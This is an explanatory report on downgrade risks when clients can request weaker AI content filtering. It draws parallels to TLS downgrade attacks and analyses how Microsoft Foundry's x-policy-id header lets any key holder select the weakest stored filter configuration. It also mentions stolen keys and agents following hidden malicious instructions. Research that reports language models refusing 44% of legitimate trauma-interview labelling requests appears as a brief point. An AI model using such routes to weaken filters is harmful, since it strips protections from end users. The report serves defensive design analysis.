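# Downgrade risks when clients can request weaker AI content filtering

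## How AI services filter content and who sets the strictness

Companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell access to AI models over the internet. A customer's software sends a prompt, and the provider returns a completion, which is the text or image the model generated. These companies also offer content filters, which are classifiers outside the model that check prompts or completions for material such as hate speech, sexual content, violence or self-harm, and block whatever exceeds a set threshold. Amazon and Microsoft also call these filters guardrails.

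A homework helper for children and a research tool for detectives need different filtering thresholds, so several providers offer different strictness levels, or safety tiers. Usually an administrator picks a tier once and the provider stores it. Some services, however, let the client specify a tier in each request. This is convenient when one application serves several kinds of people, but it also lets the client influence how closely the provider checks the request.

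In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, attackers could push two computers into using weak encryption that both still supported. This technique is called a downgrade attack. Adjustable filters raise a similar question about who can obtain a weaker tier than the responsible party intended, and what stops them. The responsible party may be the provider that runs the model, or the customer, meaning the organisation that builds an application on the model and answers for what the application shows its end users.

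### Three layers of protection

Content filters are one protection among several. While preparing its Astra model for release in 2026, OpenAI described a three-layer safety approach: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection.

Developers train a model to decline some requests, and the model itself writes the refusal as its answer. These trained refusals can be frequent. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers used language models to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44% of the requests on average. The most common justification was that the survivors' accounts were too graphic.

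Content filters operate outside the model. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, they form a barrier against harmful output but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". When a filter blocks a response, the service clears the text and gives the model no feedback about it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar system, in which a blocked prompt produces an error and a blocked completion usually arrives empty, with a code that names the filter as the reason. A newer design, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), uses "activation classifiers" that monitor the model while it generates an answer and can stop it partway. These classifiers are still separate from the refusals the model has learned.

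Account monitoring covers longer periods. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for recurring signs of abuse and may then select a sample of a customer's prompts and completions for review. AI systems review the sample first, and authorised employees review it where necessary. If the abuse is severe or repeated, Microsoft may slow down or suspend the customer's account.

A request-level setting can change only the content filter. The researchers working with the firearm interviews could have switched off every filter and still met refusals, because the refusals came from the model. A request can also include instructions that steer the model's tone or role, but that is a different mechanism. A filter setting also does not turn off monitoring, which Microsoft modifies only for customers that apply and are approved.

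A weak filter matters even though two other layers remain. OpenAI tests its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round trained refusals, without the full set of production safeguards. OpenAI says the additional classifiers make it much harder for users to get harmful help, so removing them reduces protection. Monitoring mostly acts after the fact and links its findings to the customer's account. To identify individual end users, Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* relies on the user information that customers choose to send with their calls.

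### The path of a request

When an end user types a question into a travel company's chat assistant, the company's server adds instructions, attaches an API key (a secret string that identifies the company to the AI provider) and sends the request. The caller is whoever or whatever sends the request with the key. Here it is the company's server, but it could also be a phone app, an agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own) or someone using a stolen key.

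The provider's system checks the key and finds the deployment that the request addresses, which is a copy of a model that the customer has set up under a name of its own. The system then works out which strictness applies, filters the prompt, runs the model, filters the completion and returns what is left. Strictness can enter at four places along the way:

- The request, in a header or a field. Anyone who can send a valid request can write it.
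- The deployment. In Microsoft's service, as Microsoft documents, a guardrail is a stored object that an administrator assigns to a deployment, and it then covers the traffic sent there.
- The account, where one setting covers every model call that the account makes.
- The organisation. Large customers hold many accounts, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a policy that a central management account can impose on all of them. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for running AI models.

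A filter setting is about as well protected as the credential that can change it, and fewer people and programs can change the setting as you go down this list. A busy application may use its key thousands of times an hour from many machines, while very few people should be able to sign in to the management account.

### When the settings disagree

Strictness can be set in several places, so the provider needs a rule for combining the settings. Let strictness be a number, where 0 means no filtering and higher numbers mean stricter filtering.

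Under an override rule, the setting in the request replaces the stored one, even if the request's setting is weaker. Under a strictest-wins rule, the system uses the strictest of all the settings that apply. A floor is a minimum strictness held on the server. Clients can request any level at or above the floor, and the system raises anything lower to the floor.

A hypothetical customer has a stored setting of 3 and a floor of 2. One request specifies 0. The last column shows, for comparison, a request that specifies 4.

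| Rule | Effective strictness | Request of 0 | Request of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | request | 0 | 4 |
| Strictest wins | max(stored, floor, request) | 3 | 4 |
| Floor | max(request, floor) | 2 | 4 |

All three rules let a caller tighten the filter. They differ only when the caller requests less filtering than the customer stored. Under the override rule, the caller's request applies regardless of the stored setting of 3 or the floor of 2. Under strictest-wins, the caller cannot weaken the filter. The floor rule lets the caller lower the setting from 3 to 2 but no further.

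Microsoft's *Configure content filters* documents a way to override the filter settings for individual calls, while AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* documents a rule that the strictest setting applies. Google lets requests set most thresholds, but customers cannot configure its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data.

Real filters have more than one strictness setting. A customer might want violence at level 1 and sexual content at level 4, with different levels for prompts and completions, so the provider has to apply its rule to each category separately. A service can also mix rules, as Google's does.

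Strictest-wins stops requests from weakening the stored setting, which makes it look like the obvious choice for security, but teams with different needs may then need separate deployments. If a company's moderation team needs level 1 and its public chatbot needs level 3, someone with administrative rights has to create a second deployment or account with a lower stored setting and keep the two separate. With a floor of 1, both teams could share a single deployment, but any caller on the public chatbot's side could also lower the filtering to level 1.

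### Why weaker tiers exist

A provider could avoid downgrade risks by applying one strict tier to everyone, but that would hinder people whose work involves the material that filters are meant to block.

In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether posts from the social network Bluesky were rude, intolerant or threatening. Microsoft's filters flagged between 130 and 324 posts per test for the three models accessed through its Azure cloud. Google's filters flagged one post in the rudeness test and none in the other two. This gap may reflect different default settings more than different classifiers. Chou and colleagues counted every flagged post as a "yes", which is reasonable when the task is to detect harmful posts but would not help a moderator who has to tell a threat from a news report that quotes one.

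Clinicians have the same problem. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, described documentation software for psychologists and psychiatrists. The self-harm filter blocked routine phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", even after the developers had relaxed the filters as far as Microsoft allowed. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system cannot inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent, and that Microsoft supports narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical settings. A few weeks later, Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, reported similar trouble with notes from doctors' appointments. Two forum posts are little evidence of how common the problem is, but the moderator's reply confirms its cause.

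Microsoft lets organisations give staff a switch that turns off harmful content protection in Copilot Chat, its workplace chatbot. It lists investigations, law enforcement and legal review among the reasons to use the switch, and its guidance for administrators adds social work. Employees see the switch only if an administrator has enabled it for them, and Microsoft keeps some protections on regardless, including those for biosecurity.

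The case for novelists is weaker. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites an earlier audit in which moderation systems flagged television violence too readily, and a crime writer could plausibly have the same problem.

Strict filters can also miss much of the harmful content. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation classifiers on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2% of the material as unsafe, Google's 1% and Meta's 28%. About nine in ten of Meta's flags were for "specialized advice", which is a normal part of a therapist's work. Of the therapist responses that human annotators marked as toxic or inappropriate, OpenAI's classifier caught only 9%, Google's 3% and Meta's 34%. A stricter tier of a classifier like this would probably catch more of these responses,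 but it would also obstruct more ordinary work.

A provider can help people whom a filter blocks by mistake without making the filter less strict. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that this can get in the way of benign users, and it lets them retry the prompt on a less capable model without loosening the filter. That does little for a psychiatrist whose notes mention suicide, because the notes are just as sensitive when a weaker model processes them.

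### Careless, compromised and ill-intentioned callers

Once weaker tiers exist, the wrong caller can end up with one in several ways, and the remedies differ.

A careless caller weakens the filter by accident. A developer may leave a test setting in a finished product, or specify nothing and never find out what the default was. Google leaves the configurable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Documentation can also mislead developers. Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels the "low" threshold as the least restrictive, but it is the strictest of the three levels because it flags everything of low severity and above. Safe defaults and a floor on strictness both help, because a careless caller isn't trying to get around them.

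A compromised caller has a genuine credential, but the wrong person controls it. Graeber's *Artificial authentication*, an analysis for the security company Red Canary, describes how adversaries with stolen keys can use a victim's existing model deployments. The thief's requests reach the provider under the customer's name. An agent can also become a compromised caller if it follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. A floor or a strictest-wins rule limits the damage as long as the stolen credential cannot alter stored settings. That condition can fail, because Graeber notes that intruders may also be able to create and delete deployments.

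An ill-intentioned caller has a valid credential and wants the weak tier for a harmful purpose. The caller could be an end user whose phone sends the request, in which case the customer can defend itself with a stored setting that the phone cannot change. The caller could also be the customer itself. A customer that administers its own account can lower its stored settings and floor, so only the provider can stop it, by setting limits that no customer can change, choosing whom to approve for weaker filters, or suspending the account once monitoring detects the abuse.

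## Downgrade attacks on TLS and the defences against them

The attacker in a TLS downgrade doesn't need a valid credential, unlike careless, compromised and ill-intentioned callers, who all hold one. The attacker controls part of the network between two computers, such as a café's wifi router, and can read, change, delay or drop the messages that pass through it. To succeed, they have to weaken the encryption without either computer ending the connection.

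### How two computers agree on encryption

TLS replaced an older protocol called SSL, and software often supports several versions of both. The relevant versions, from oldest to newest, are SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Each version also offers a choice of cipher suites, which are combinations of algorithms for agreeing on a key, encrypting data and detecting tampering. There were more than 300 standardised suites by April 2015 (Dowling and Stebila, *Modelling ciphersuite and version negotiation in the TLS protocol*, 2015).

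The computers settle on a version and a suite in an opening exchange called the handshake. Up to TLS 1.2, it works roughly like this:

1. The client, usually a browser, sends the highest version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites.
2. The server picks a version and one of the client's suites, and replies with its choices and a random number of its own.
3. The server sends a certificate, which ties its long-term public key to its name. The two sides then exchange the values they need to compute a shared secret.
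4. Each side sends a "Finished" message. This contains a code computed from the shared secret and from that side's record of the handshake so far. If the two records differ, the codes fail to match and the connection ends.

The rule for choosing a version is short. If the client's highest version is v_C and the server supports the set of versions V_S, the server picks

v = max{u ∈ V_S : u ≤ v_C}

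If a browser supports versions up to TLS 1.2 and a server supports versions up to TLS 1.1, they use TLS 1.1. The server chooses the cipher suite it ranks highest from the client's list.

The first two messages are unprotected because the computers don't share a key yet, so an attacker can edit the client's list on its way to the server. The Finished messages should expose the edit, since the client's record has the original list and the server's has the altered one. In most TLS downgrades, this check failed or never applied.

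### Why the weak options stayed

In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong cryptography, so SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included deliberately weak "export" cipher suites, which limited keys to 512 bits for RSA and Diffie-Hellman, the two main methods of key exchange. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), the designers meant these keys to be breakable only by the US National Security Agency. After two decades of improvements in computers and algorithms, university researchers could break them too.

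The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 formally deprecated the export suites. But Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found that TLS libraries still contained the code for them and that some servers still accepted them. An operator who removes an old option may cut off a customer with old software, and will probably hear about it, while leaving the option in causes no visible problem. Keeping the export suites also looked safe, because the handshake was supposed to select the strongest option that both sides supported, and modern browsers no longer offered export suites.

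Old versions also survived because some servers had faulty software. When a client offered a version they didn't recognise, these servers returned an error instead of replying with a lower version. Browser makers worked around the fault by making browsers try again with an older version. Users could then reach the faulty servers, but a browser couldn't tell a faulty server from an attacker blocking its first attempt.

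### From cipher rollback to Logjam

SSL 2.0 had no check on the negotiation. *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1997, revised from a November 1996 conference paper) described how an attacker could edit the list of cipher suites and leave both sides with export-grade encryption, even if both preferred something stronger. The paper called the result "least common denominator" security. SSL 3.0 fixed this flaw by introducing the check in the Finished messages. Two decades later, *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) reported that 10% of web servers still supported SSL 2.0.

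The next attack, POODLE, left the handshake's check intact and exploited the way browsers retry failed connections. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) describes how the attacker blocks each connection attempt that uses TLS until the browser tries SSL 3.0. The attacker then exploits a flaw in how SSL 3.0 handles padding, the filler bytes that bring a message up to a fixed block size. With a script running in the victim's browser to generate requests, the attacker can recover a login cookie using an average of 256 requests per byte.

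Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment* reports that when the attack became public, 96.9% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains supported SSL 3.0, which left them exposed on the server side. Only 1,186 of those sites, about 0.2%, supported nothing newer. Old clients and servers with faulty version handling also contributed to the compatibility problem.

FREAK, which Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues say was announced on March 3, 2015, depended on a bug in client software. Several widely used TLS libraries accepted a short export RSA key during an ordinary RSA handshake, where no such key should appear. An attacker could request the export suite from the server, pass the server's short key to the client, and break the key. Many servers reused the same short key for days, so the attacker could work on it in advance. The researchers factored such keys within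 hours on rented cloud computers. Beurdouche and colleagues list most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop browsers among the vulnerable clients.

Later in 2015, Logjam did the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It worked even against clients that correctly implemented the TLS specification.

| Attack | Weak option | Servers that still supported it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher rollback | SSL 2.0 | 10% of web servers | Bhargavan and colleagues, January 2016 |
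| POODLE | SSL 3.0 | 96.9% of popular HTTPS sites | Censys, October 2014 |
| FREAK | Export RSA | More than 25% of HTTPS servers | Beurdouche and colleagues, scans from 2015 |
| Logjam | Export Diffie-Hellman | 8.4% of popular HTTPS sites | Adrian and colleagues, March 2015 |

"Popular" here means among the million most visited domains, so the rows have different denominators. They also cover only servers, although both attacks depended on the client too. POODLE required a browser that would fall back to SSL 3.0, and FREAK required a client with the bug.

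### Logjam step by step

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the server chooses a large prime p and a number g. The server picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p, and the client picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p. Both can then compute g^(ab) mod p, from which they derive their keys. An eavesdropper sees every message but not a or b, and would have to compute a discrete logarithm to recover b, which is impractical if p is large enough. In 2015, ordinary Diffie-Hellman suites, known as DHE, mostly used 1,024-bit primes, and the export version allowed no more than 512 bits.

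In Logjam, the client's opening message offers DHE and no export suites. The attacker replaces the list of suites with export DHE alone. The server still supports that suite for old clients, so it accepts. The attacker changes the suite named in the server's reply back to ordinary DHE. The server then sends its 512-bit prime, g and g^b, all signed with its long-term key, and the attacker forwards this message unchanged.

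At this point the two sides have different records of the negotiation:

| | Client's record | Server's record |
|---|---|---|
| Suites the client offered | Ordinary DHE, among others | Export DHE only |
| Suite the server chose | Ordinary DHE | Export DHE |
| Prime in use | 512 bits | 512 bits |

The server's signature is genuine, and it covers p, g, g^b and the two random numbers, but not the name of the cipher suite. Export and ordinary DHE also use the same message format, so the client cannot tell from either the signature or the format that the server was answering a different request. The client could have rejected the prime for being too short, but many clients accepted whatever size the server sent.

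The Finished messages were the second chance to detect the change of key exchange, and here the two sides' records of the handshake do conflict. But the codes in those messages depend on the shared secret from the weakened key exchange. An attacker who can compute b also knows that secret and can produce whatever code each side expects.

The attacker has to finish all of this before the client gives up waiting. Adrian and colleagues did most of the computation in advance, which was practical because the slow part depends only on the prime and many servers used the same primes. Of the popular sites that supported export DHE, 82% used one prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server, and another 10% used a second. The team spent about a week of computing on each prime. After that, finding an individual b took a median of 70 seconds. Some command-line programs wait that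 long by default, and the researchers found ways to keep browsers waiting too.

Wagner and Schneier had described a closely related flaw almost two decades earlier. They noted that the server's signature in SSL 3.0 did not cover the field that names the type of key exchange, so an attacker might get a client to read signed Diffie-Hellman values as an RSA key. They also proposed a general rule, the Horton principle: "authenticate what was meant, not what was said." As Dowling and Stebila recount, other researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2012. TLS 1.2 still had this gap in the signature when Logjam appeared.

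### A definition of downgrade security

A downgrade can happen even when the client and server agree on what they negotiated. In POODLE, both negotiate SSL 3.0, and their records of the final handshake match. A definition that required the two sides to disagree would cover Logjam but miss POODLE. *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, a set of slides by Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues on the 2016 paper, makes the general point that authentication doesn't guarantee the negotiation of a strong mode.

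Bhargavan and colleagues instead compare the outcome with what would have happened without an attacker. Each side starts with a configuration, which lists the versions, algorithms and keys it will accept. A function called Nego takes two configurations and returns the mode (the version, suite and other parameters) that the two sides would choose if nobody interfered. A protocol is downgrade secure if the agreed mode always equals Nego's result for the two honest configurations, even with an attacker on the network.

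In symbols, let π be one side's session, with configuration π.cfg and agreed mode π.mode. Its partner π′ is a session in the opposite role with the same identifier. In TLS, the pair of random numbers from the opening messages can serve as that identifier. The session π has been downgraded if it completes and has a partner π′ for which

DP(π.cfg, π′.cfg) holds and π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg)

The paper adds a subscript to Nego that orders the two configurations according to whether π belongs to the client or the server. An attacker's advantage is the probability of causing at least one downgraded session, and a secure protocol keeps that probability negligible.

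Logjam and POODLE both count as downgrades. In Logjam, the client and server configurations would have produced ordinary DHE with a prime of, say, 1,024 bits, but the client's session completes with a 512-bit prime. In POODLE, the configurations would have produced TLS 1.2, but the session completes with SSL 3.0. FREAK also violates a more basic requirement in the paper, negotiation correctness, which says that a session must never end in a mode that its own configuration rules out. The FREAK clients used an export key even though they had export suites switched off.

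The condition DP, for "downgrade protection", specifies the pairs of configurations for which a protocol guarantees protection. Some such condition is unavoidable because, as the paper notes, no sound cryptographic method can stop an attacker from moving two sides to a completely broken mode that both have enabled. A protocol that guaranteed nothing would still meet the definition, so protocols should be judged by how much they guarantee. For SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, the paper proves protection that depends only on one side's own configuration, which must require the partner to authenticate with genuine keys and strong signature algorithms. For TLS up to 1.2, a client is protected only under much narrower conditions, such as when it refuses every weak group and algorithm itself.

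The paper proves that if a protocol meets the definition of downgrade security, only the modes that honest parties would choose without an attacker's interference affect the security of authentication. An operator could then keep a weak option for an occasional old client without endangering anyone else.

### Authenticating the whole negotiation

The Finished messages in SSL 3.0 already covered nearly the whole handshake, including the list of cipher suites. But their key depends on the shared secret, so they protect the negotiation only if the attacker can't compute that secret in time. An attacker who can trick both sides into using even one weak key exchange can undermine that protection.

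TLS 1.3 relies on the server's long-term key instead. The server uses this key to sign the full transcript of the handshake up to that point, including both opening messages. If an attacker edits the client's list, the signature no longer matches the client's transcript, and breaking the key exchange doesn't let the attacker forge a new one. For this to work, the client has to accept only genuine server keys and only strong signature and hash algorithms. The hash matters because the server signs a short digest of the transcript, so if an attacker can construct two transcripts with the same digest, one signature will be valid for both.

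The signed transcript also has to be complete. In draft 10 of TLS 1.3, the running digest restarted whenever the server asked the client to retry with a different Diffie-Hellman group. The signature therefore did not cover the first attempt, and an attacker could sometimes influence the choice of group. Bhargavan and colleagues worked with the protocol's designers on a fix, and draft 11 continued the digest across retries.

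Proofs about negotiation depend heavily on their assumptions. Dowling and Stebila proved in April 2015 that TLS negotiates cipher suites securely if every suite is secure by itself and has its own long-term key. The proof was sound, but ordinary servers used one key for many suites, including weak ones. Logjam, which became public soon after the proof, worked against such servers. Bhargavan and colleagues later called the separate-keys assumption "somewhat unrealistic".

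### Protecting the choice of version

Signing the transcript doesn't help when the client abandons one handshake and starts another. Each handshake has its own transcript, so the transcript of the successful handshake doesn't include the failed attempts. Dowling and Stebila showed formally that TLS version negotiation is secure if and only if clients never retry with an older version.

The fallback signal, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 7507 in 2015, lets a server detect that a client is retrying with an older version. The client adds a special value, which doesn't stand for any real suite, to its list of cipher suites in the new handshake. A server that recognises the value rejects the connection if it supports a higher version than the one the client is now offering.

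Suppose a browser and a server both support TLS 1.2, and an attacker blocks the first connection attempt. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and includes the signal. The server refuses the connection because it supports a higher version than the one offered. An old server that supports nothing newer than TLS 1.0 ignores the signal, which it doesn't recognise, and connects as before. If the attacker removes the signal in transit, the Finished messages should reveal the change.

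Möller and colleagues acknowledge that POODLE still works if only the client or only the server supports the signal and both allow SSL 3.0. The client should also step down one version at a time, because the server may reject the connection if the client skips the highest version they both support. *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014), the blog post that announced the attack, reported that Chrome and Google's servers had supported the signal since February 2014 without compatibility problems. A deeper limitation is that the signal depends on the older version's Finished messages, so it offers no protection if an attacker can forge them, as in Logjam.

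TLS 1.3 added a second mechanism to protect clients that also support TLS 1.2, as many must. Because server signatures cover the version in 1.3 but not in 1.2, an attacker could push a connection down to 1.2 and attack it there. The designers couldn't change what the old signatures covered without breaking old software, so they changed the contents of a field the signatures already covered, the server's random number.

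Bhargavan and colleagues proposed that servers put their highest supported version into the random number they send during the handshake. The final standard, RFC 8446 from 2018, uses a fixed marker in the last eight bytes of that number. A server that supports TLS 1.3 inserts the marker whenever it agrees to an older version. A client that also supports 1.3 checks for the marker and ends the connection if it appears, because the two should have chosen 1.3. Older clients treat the marker as part of the random number and continue connecting.

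This defence works only if the server writes the marker, the client checks for it and the server signs its random number during the key exchange. Kohlweiss and colleagues therefore exclude RSA key transport, an older method in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's public key and the server signs nothing during the handshake. With that method, an attacker who changes the random number has to defeat only the Finished messages.

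Wagner and Schneier describe an earlier use of this trick, a scheme by the cryptographer Paul Kocher for detecting attempts to push SSL 3.0 clients down to SSL 2.0. Clients that supported SSL 3.0 put a recognisable pattern into the padding of an RSA-encrypted message, where older clients put random bytes. Servers that supported SSL 3.0 refused any SSL 2.0 connection in which they found the pattern. This worked only because RSA was the sole key exchange in SSL 2.0, so every client had to send an RSA-encrypted message.

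### Removing weak options

Removing weak options is the simplest defence, and it needs less cooperation than the signals do. If either the browser or the server refuses SSL 3.0, POODLE can't happen between them. After Logjam, the major browsers began to reject short Diffie-Hellman primes, which protected their users even on sites that never changed their settings. Adrian and colleagues recommended a minimum of 1,024 bits for browsers and 2,048 for servers. They set the browser minimum lower to accommodate existing servers, even though they judged that a government could plausibly break 1,024-bit groups.

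Removing an old option causes problems for whoever still depends on it. Möller warned that Chrome's plan to stop falling back to SSL 3.0 would break some sites, and Google initially recommended the fallback signal because disabling SSL 3.0 caused significant compatibility problems. Operators moved quickly after an attack became public. Ristić, in *Cryptography & Security Newsletter*, reported that support for SSL 3.0 had fallen to 60.6% in the November 2014 results of SSL Pulse, a regular survey of popular websites. Content delivery networks such as Akamai and Cloudflare, which serve many sites at once, led the change.

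A disabled option can still be exploited if its code remains. The clients vulnerable to FREAK neither offered nor knowingly accepted export suites, but their leftover code for handling those suites made the attack possible. Beurdouche and colleagues found the flaw by sending TLS libraries sequences of messages that the standard forbids and checking which ones they accepted. Six of the eight libraries they tested had serious flaws of this kind. Disabling an option therefore works only if the implementation is also correct, so deleting the old code is safer.

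### Remembering that a site is secure

The most drastic downgrade on the web removes TLS altogether. If a user types a site's name without "https", the browser may first make an unencrypted request, which an attacker can intercept and answer. The browser and the site then never perform a TLS handshake, so none of TLS's protections apply.

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) addresses this by letting a site send a header over a secure connection that tells the browser to use only HTTPS for a stated period, often a year. Until the period ends, the browser converts unencrypted links to that site into secure ones before it sends anything. It also stops users from clicking past certificate warnings, which would otherwise give the attacker another way in.

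HSTS works only if the browser has learned the site's policy before the attack. On a first visit, or after the stored policy has expired, an attacker can intercept the unencrypted request and keep the HSTS header from arriving. Browser makers reduce this gap by shipping a built-in list of sites that require HTTPS. HSTS doesn't control which TLS version or cipher suite is used, so a site that uses it still needs the other defences.

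### A passkey downgrade in 2025

The same pattern has turned up in login systems. A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect it. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Proofpoint described a way around this protection for accounts that use Microsoft's login service. A phishing site relays the victim's login and presents itself to the service as a browser that doesn't support passkeys. The service then offers another login method, and the attacker captures the session once the victim has logged in. At the time, Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique.

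The attack doesn't break the passkey's cryptography. It works because the service acts on an unverified statement about what the client can do and keeps a weaker sign-in method available for people who need one. The reliance on an unverified statement is also why the comparison with request-level AI filter settings is worth testing. Signing the passkey exchange more thoroughly wouldn't help, because that exchange never takes place. An organisation can prevent this by accepting only passkeys for its most important accounts, but it then has to provide a recovery process for people who lose their devices, and that process can become the next weak option.

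## Microsoft Foundry: a request header that replaces the deployment's filter

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running AI models, also lets a client influence which protection applies to its requests. Customers store named filter configurations on the platform, and a request can name one of them in the x-policy-id header. That configuration then replaces the one an administrator assigned to the deployment. The header is meant for this, so the caller doesn't have to pretend anything, unlike the phishing site in the passkey attack.

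### Categories, severities and the default

Microsoft sorts harmful content into four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its classifiers assign a text or image one of four severity levels in each category.

| Severity | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing harmful, though related words may appear in a medical or news context |
| Low | Prejudiced views, mild depictions in fiction, personal experiences |
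| Medium | Graphic depictions, bullying, content that promotes harmful acts |
| High | Extremist content, explicit depictions, endorsement of serious harm |

An administrator chooses a threshold for each category, separately for prompts and completions. The filter blocks content whose severity is at or above the threshold, so a lower threshold blocks more. Safe content always passes, so the threshold can be low, medium or high. The default is medium in all four categories, which blocks medium and high severity content and lets low severity content through.

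The detailed definitions show why customers move the threshold in both directions. Low-severity self-harm content includes text from people who describe their own experiences and look for professional help, so the strictest threshold can block someone asking for support. Medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide that don't endorse it, so the default can block a history lesson.

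Any customer can choose among the three thresholds. Turning a filter off, or letting it report severity without blocking anything, requires Microsoft's approval.

The defaults also depend on when a deployment was created. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, new deployments of GPT text models began blocking detected jailbreak attempts by default in July 2024. Existing deployments kept their configuration, so an older one may lack this protection without anyone choosing to omit it.

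### How the header works

Creating a configuration requires an administrative role. The administrator creates it in the Foundry portal or through Azure Resource Manager, the interface for managing resources in Microsoft's cloud, and then assigns it to one or more deployments. It applies to all calls to those deployments except those that include the header. Microsoft says a configuration named in the header "will override the deployment-level configuration", and the override applies only to that call.

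Because the header overrides the deployment's filter, an application with one deployment can tighten the filter for a child's question and loosen it for a moderator's. Microsoft documented the header fairly recently. Its guide to configuring content filters didn't mention it in March 2025.

The caller can only name a filter configuration that already exists, and cannot define one in the request. If the name is unknown, the service returns an InvalidContentFilterPolicy error instead of a completion, so a mistyped name stops the call rather than leaving it unfiltered.

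That can be disruptive. In *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Zamanpour (2026) reported that the error in its title suddenly appeared on all models one afternoon in March. The post doesn't mention the header, and the moderator's public reply gave no cause. Replacing the content filters on one model got around the problem.

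The header also doesn't work for chat requests that contain images. The service applies "the default guardrail" to those requests instead. Microsoft's standard settings for chat models that accept images block medium severity and above in all four categories. Microsoft doesn't specify whether "default" means these settings or the configuration assigned to the deployment. An administrator whose deployment is stricter than the standard would need to test which one applies.

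### A resource with two configurations

Suppose a company that makes software for schools has one Foundry resource, which contains its deployments, configurations and API keys. One configuration, "Pupils", has a low threshold in every category. The other, "Teachers", has a high threshold so that teachers can prepare lessons about war and genocide. An administrator has assigned Pupils to the deployment behind the pupils' chatbot, and the chatbot's server holds a valid key.

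The documentation implies the following results for text requests to that deployment:

| Name in the header | Configuration that applies | Severities blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No header | Pupils | Low, medium, high |
| Pupils | Pupils | Low, medium, high |
| Teachers | Teachers | High only |
| Unknown name | None, because the call fails | No completion returned |

So a caller with the key can name either configuration. The only check on the name that Microsoft describes is whether the configuration exists, not whether this caller or deployment should be allowed to use it.

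The company can't solve this by giving the chatbot a more limited key. Microsoft warns that API keys give full access to the resource and that customers can't restrict them "to specific users or actions". In separate guidance for developers, Microsoft advises against keys partly because they give elevated permissions to anyone who uses them, for any task.

The recommended alternative is Microsoft Entra ID, an identity service that gives each person or program its own login and role. One such role lets its holder call models but not view keys or create content filters. Microsoft doesn't list choosing an existing filter with the header among the things this role can't do. Entra ID therefore limits what the credential allows, but its holder can probably still choose between Pupils and Teachers.

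The roles do limit what a misused login can do. None of the roles in Microsoft's *Configuring RBAC for Azure OpenAI identities* can both call models through Entra ID and create content filters, although the role that can create filters can also view the keys. Someone who takes over the chatbot's login could therefore name the Teachers configuration but couldn't create an even weaker one.

The weakest configuration in the resource thus becomes the minimum level of filtering, even though nobody chose it for that purpose. If the resource holds n configurations with strictness s₁, …, sₙ in some category, the weakest filtering a caller can obtain in that category is min(s₁, …, sₙ). Each call uses one whole configuration, so a caller cannot combine one that is lenient on violence with another that is lenient on sexual content in the same call.

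In the example, this accidental floor still blocks high-severity content. It could be lower for a customer that Microsoft has approved to turn filters off. If that customer has stored a configuration with no filtering, the documentation doesn't describe any further approval that a caller needs to select it by name.

Several other points that matter to an administrator are undocumented:

- whether a deployment can refuse the header, or accept only certain names
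- whether a configuration has to be assigned to some deployment before a request can name it
- whether the service looks for the name only within the same resource
- whether the header accepts Microsoft's built-in configurations as well as custom ones

It is also unclear how the company would notice that a call had used Teachers. Microsoft's sample response gives the severity in each category and whether the service filtered the content, but not the name of the configuration. If a response from the pupils' chatbot is rated "medium" and wasn't filtered, the company could infer that the Pupils configuration wasn't applied. But the response goes to the caller, so this check is more likely to reveal the company's own mistakes than a thief's calls.

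In a sensible design, the company's server sets the header and pupils cannot change it. The risk arises when a developer lets the server pass on headers from the pupil's device, puts the key in a phone app, or loses the key to criminals such as Storm-2139, a group that misused stolen keys for Microsoft's AI service. It is safest to assume that anyone with a key can use every configuration in the resource. The company could therefore keep Teachers in a second resource with its own key, which should work because customers create configurations within a resource. It should also delete unused relaxed configurations.

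### Agents have their own guardrail

A stored setting can also replace the deployment's filter. Foundry customers can assign a guardrail to an agent, and Microsoft says this guardrail "fully overrides" the one on the agent's model. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's. Agent guardrails were still in preview in June 2026.

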